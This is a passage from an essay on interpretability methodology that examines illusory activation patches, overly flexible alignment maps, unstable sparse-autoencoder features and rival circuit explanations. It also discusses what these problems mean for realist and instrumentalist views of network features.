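Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so its output equals x. The third number carries the input to the output. Patching the third number from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two numbers, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5. Makelov and colleagues call the third number's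 direction faithful and the mixed direction illusory.

Wu and colleagues then applied the illusion test to the faithful direction. They removed the part of it that has no effect on the output and patched along what remained. The output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the faithful direction seemed to be an illusion too.

Patching along a direction normally requires a direction of length 1. What remains of the direction here is shorter, and the reply's result depends on not rescaling it. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. But the mixed direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and it is all that remains of both. Without rescaling, the mixed direction does better than the faithful one, with an output of 2.6. The test can't pick out the faithful direction in the toy network in either case, which supports the reply's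 conclusion better than its own arithmetic does. The test should be more informative about GPT-2's neurons, where 768 of 3,072 dimensions remain.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction among the neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model can lose about half its preference for the right name without behaving any differently, as when its confidence falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2 usually favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Losing 46.7% of such a preference brings the odds down to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real effect, though too small to change most answers. Wu and colleagues also object that, in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and never tested it on others, so it may only produce one particular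 answer.

The two groups got similar results on the task with names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the residual stream after layer 8 gave the predicted answer about 70% of the time, and patching the layer's neurons did so about 4% of the time. The groups disagree about whether a route that the network could use, but doesn't, counts as part of how it works. Such a route counts if the question is what would happen under every possible change. If the question is how the network produced its answer, the two-neuron example is a clear case where the route doesn't count.

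### When a part has more effect than the whole

It is a warning sign if patching one direction has a larger effect than patching all the activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that if a change in activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching everything. For example, the effects of the two diagonals, 1 and −1, add up to 0. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

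This can happen even when the network does use the concept. Suppose the output is the sum of two activations, and changing the input adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second. Patching both activations raises the output by 1. Patching along a direction tilted 22.5 degrees from the first towards the second raises it by 1.21, because the patch also adds 0.35 to the second activation.

Researchers usually train a direction by rewarding a larger effect, which can produce one that changes the output more than replacing the whole input does. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, patching one learned direction just before the output changed its verdict about three times as much as replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such an excess on almost all of their tasks, across fourteen models. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect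 of replacing the whole input.

Makelov and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the effect of patching everything at the same place. If that has no effect but patching a learned direction does, the direction's success is not evidence that the network uses that place. This check is easy and sensible, but it measures only the size of an effect. It would not flag the mixed direction in the toy network, because patching that direction has exactly the same effect as patching everything. It would flag the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, whose effect is 140.7% compared with 123.6% for patching everything, although Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses that direction.

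### Rival circuits in a tiny network

Researchers can avoid all these problems and still be left with several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many by studying networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

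Both of the usual strategies for explaining a network gave more than one explanation of a network that computes XOR. The first strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then work out what its neurons mean. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for its variables in the network. Both XOR algorithms tested this way matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

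One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is how many of its two inputs are 1. If researchers treat activations of 1 and 2 as "yes", the neuron computes "at least one input is 1". If they treat only 2 as "yes", it computes "both inputs are 1". Each computation could be a step in a different algorithm for XOR.

Some philosophers welcome multiple explanations, because a biologist and a chemist can both explain the same cell correctly. Méloux and colleagues excluded this harmless kind of variety by fixing in advance what they wanted to explain and what would count as an explanation. The explanations that met their criteria still differ about which algorithm the network follows or where in the network it runs.

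We can infer little about large language models from these counts. A larger network has more places where a variable could be stored, but a harder task also gives researchers more ways to rule out an algorithm. The experiment does show that thousands of rival explanations can get perfect scores on the standard tests, and nobody can list the rivals for a large model.

### Alignment maps that can fit anything

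To test an algorithm by interchange intervention, researchers need an alignment map, a rule that translates between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Most use a linear map, which assumes that each variable corresponds to one or more directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any function.

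They proved that under certain assumptions, any algorithm then matches any network that gives the same answers. One is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost. Another is that researchers can obtain any possible output by changing a layer's activations. The theorem also requires that the possible inputs can be listed one by one and that each layer has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

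An unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. Because the activations are different for every input, the map can use them to identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it, and then choose activations that produce the required output. The network only has to preserve the input and respond to the edited activations.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also works in practice. Using flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the task with names, even though the language models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that even a linear map can learn part of the task, since it sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

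Some published matches may still be real, but these results show that an accuracy of 100% is weak evidence for a match unless researchers also report how flexible the map was and how accurate it was on a random network.

### Features that change with the random seed

An SAE starts training from random directions. If it finds the network's own features, two runs on the same model and data should find the same ones, even from different starting directions. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared such runs for SAEs of about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared. SAEs with a popular newer design, which keeps only a fixed number of features active, were less consistent than older ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

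The other 70% could still be real. Suppose the layer has about 440,000 features and each run finds a random 131,000 of them. Each feature found in one run would then have a 30% chance of turning up in another. If so, a large enough SAE should find nearly the same features in every run. If the overlap stayed low no matter how large the SAE was, the directions would look more like products of each run's starting point.

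Lin and Liu describe experiments by Patrick Leask and colleagues in which about a third of a larger SAE's features were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model, which is consistent with the idea that small SAEs lack the capacity to represent every feature. But many of the larger SAE's features also broke down into combinations of simpler ones, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so size seems to affect how an SAE divides concepts into features as well as how many features it finds.

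Xiangchen Song and colleagues, also in 2025, reported an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched features of separate runs, after choosing the SAE design for consistency. This is encouraging, but the average could come from 60% of features matching perfectly and 40% having a similarity of 0.5, so it doesn't show that 80% of features recur. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues still list instability across seeds among the known failures of these methods.

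Part of the difficulty is that many SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations while keeping the sum of the feature strengths low. One feature with a strength of 2 and two copies of it with a strength of 1 each have the same sum and reconstruct the same activations, so the training doesn't favor either. Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a list of features is the right one, because different lists can achieve it. Training more strongly for few active features tends to make the list look more readable, but often makes the reconstruction less accurate.

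The forum essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed* considers activations that lie along a curve, as those for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. It argues that there are many ways to divide a curve into features, and that the activations don't show which parts of it matter to later layers. On this view, rerunning the SAE is the wrong test, because even a perfectly stable list of features could divide the curve differently from the network. Consistency across runs is necessary for believing that an SAE has found the network's features, but it isn't sufficient.

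### Non-uniqueness when scientists use networks

The problem has wider consequences when scientists hope to learn something new about the world from a network. Yao and Hagar (2023), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, distinguish scientists who only use a network's output from those who want to adopt the features it has captured. The second group must choose between mathematical, diagnostic and real-world features. For example, someone studying a network that detects heart disease from electrical recordings might describe the same internal variable as a frequency in the signal, a sign that doctors could look for, or a property of the heart muscle.

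Scientists usually rely on background knowledge to choose one feature over another. But networks would be most valuable in new fields, where such knowledge is scarce and background assumptions can't show that the chosen feature is real. Yao and Hagar conclude that scientists exploring such a field should use features to refine their methods and suggest research, not as full evidence. They also want scientists to explain their choice and keep several options open. This is good advice for exploration, although a feature can become evidence later if a separate experiment confirms it.

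McCormick (2026) similarly argues in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that when a model learns from many indirect measurements, incompatible mechanisms usually predict almost the same relationships within the range of those data. A network can therefore predict very well, or a language model can give a coherent explanation, without having found the actual mechanism.

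Training on more varied data can reduce this non-uniqueness. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark trained networks on standard physics problems and compared the theories the networks learned. As the training covered more physical systems, the theories tended to converge, though sometimes into separate groups. This trend suggests that some non-uniqueness comes from narrow training rather than from networks as such, although convergence does not prove that a theory is right.

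### Ways to respond

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the alignment map, usually to linear functions. This blocks the general form of the lookup-table trick, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which the test can't justify. A network that stored a variable along a curve might fail the test even though it does represent the variable. The restriction also isn't enough, because the misleading patches in GPT-2 used a single direction, which is about as restricted as a map can be.

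Richer interventions can rule out more rival explanations. Changing both of the neurons that do the same job at once settles the question for that case. For the diagonal, researchers can compare its effect with that of patching everything, or check whether later layers respond as they do on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a given token must pass through it. But more interventions help only if the rival explanations predict different results and the interventions are clean. A patch that produces activations no input could produce may show only how the network behaves in a situation that never occurs.

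When rival explanations remain, researchers can report all of them and say what they have in common. For example, a paper on the task with names could say that the signal about name order passes through the residual stream after layer 8, and leave open whether the neurons of that layer contain features that cancel each other. This is the most honest option, but it is practical only when the set of explanations is small or easy to describe, because readers would learn little from a list of 45,000.

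It can also be reasonable to accept several descriptions as equally good. If two descriptions can be translated into each other without changing any prediction, as with the curve and the ten overlapping features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, there is nothing left to discover about which is correct. But if they predict different results for an experiment nobody has run, calling them equally good hides a gap in the evidence.

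### What each philosophical view should conclude

Realists can still hold that a network computes in one particular way, but they can't treat a successful intervention as showing which way. They should believe what is common to all the explanations that still fit the evidence and suspend judgement about the rest, much as a structural realist would. Those who hold that unused routes are not part of the mechanism should also require evidence that the network uses the feature on ordinary inputs.

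The diagonal is the most awkward case for an entity realist, because an experimenter can use it to control the output reliably, much like Hacking's reason for believing in electrons. The natural answer is Sidzińska's weaker claim that something real produced the effect but the manipulation didn't show exactly what. That claim is correct here, because the cause was the neuron that the patch switched on. But accepting it means that control is not enough to identify a feature. An entity realist should also ask whether the same thing causes the output when nobody interferes.

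Instrumentalists have the least to retract, since they never claimed that the feature was unique. Someone who edits a fact through a route the network does not normally use has still edited it. But instrumentalists should still care about rival features, because two features that work equally well today may give different results on a new input. An edit that changes the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome may not change its answer about the country. The diagonal is also useless for forecasting the network's output, since its value varies from one input to the next while the output stays at 0.

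### What would make uniqueness credible

A convincing result would have to start with networks whose workings are known. Researchers can already compile a chosen algorithm into a network's weights, so they could give such networks to teams who don't know the algorithm and ask them to find its variables. The teams would have to fix the permitted maps beforehand, then find the right algorithm and reject its rivals. Rejecting the rivals is the more important requirement, because Méloux and colleagues found that a network can match two algorithms perfectly. If the compiled network also matched another algorithm, the teams should report both.

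The same procedure would then have to work on an ordinary trained model. Independent teams using different methods and random seeds should find the same feature, apart from differences in sign or scale, and should not find it in copies of the model with random weights. They should also specify in advance the strongest rival explanations and an intervention whose result would depend on which explanation is correct. If only one explanation fit the results, even after outsiders proposed new rivals and these were tested too, it would be reasonable to speak of *the* feature. For most features reported in large language models, nobody has yet tried this.
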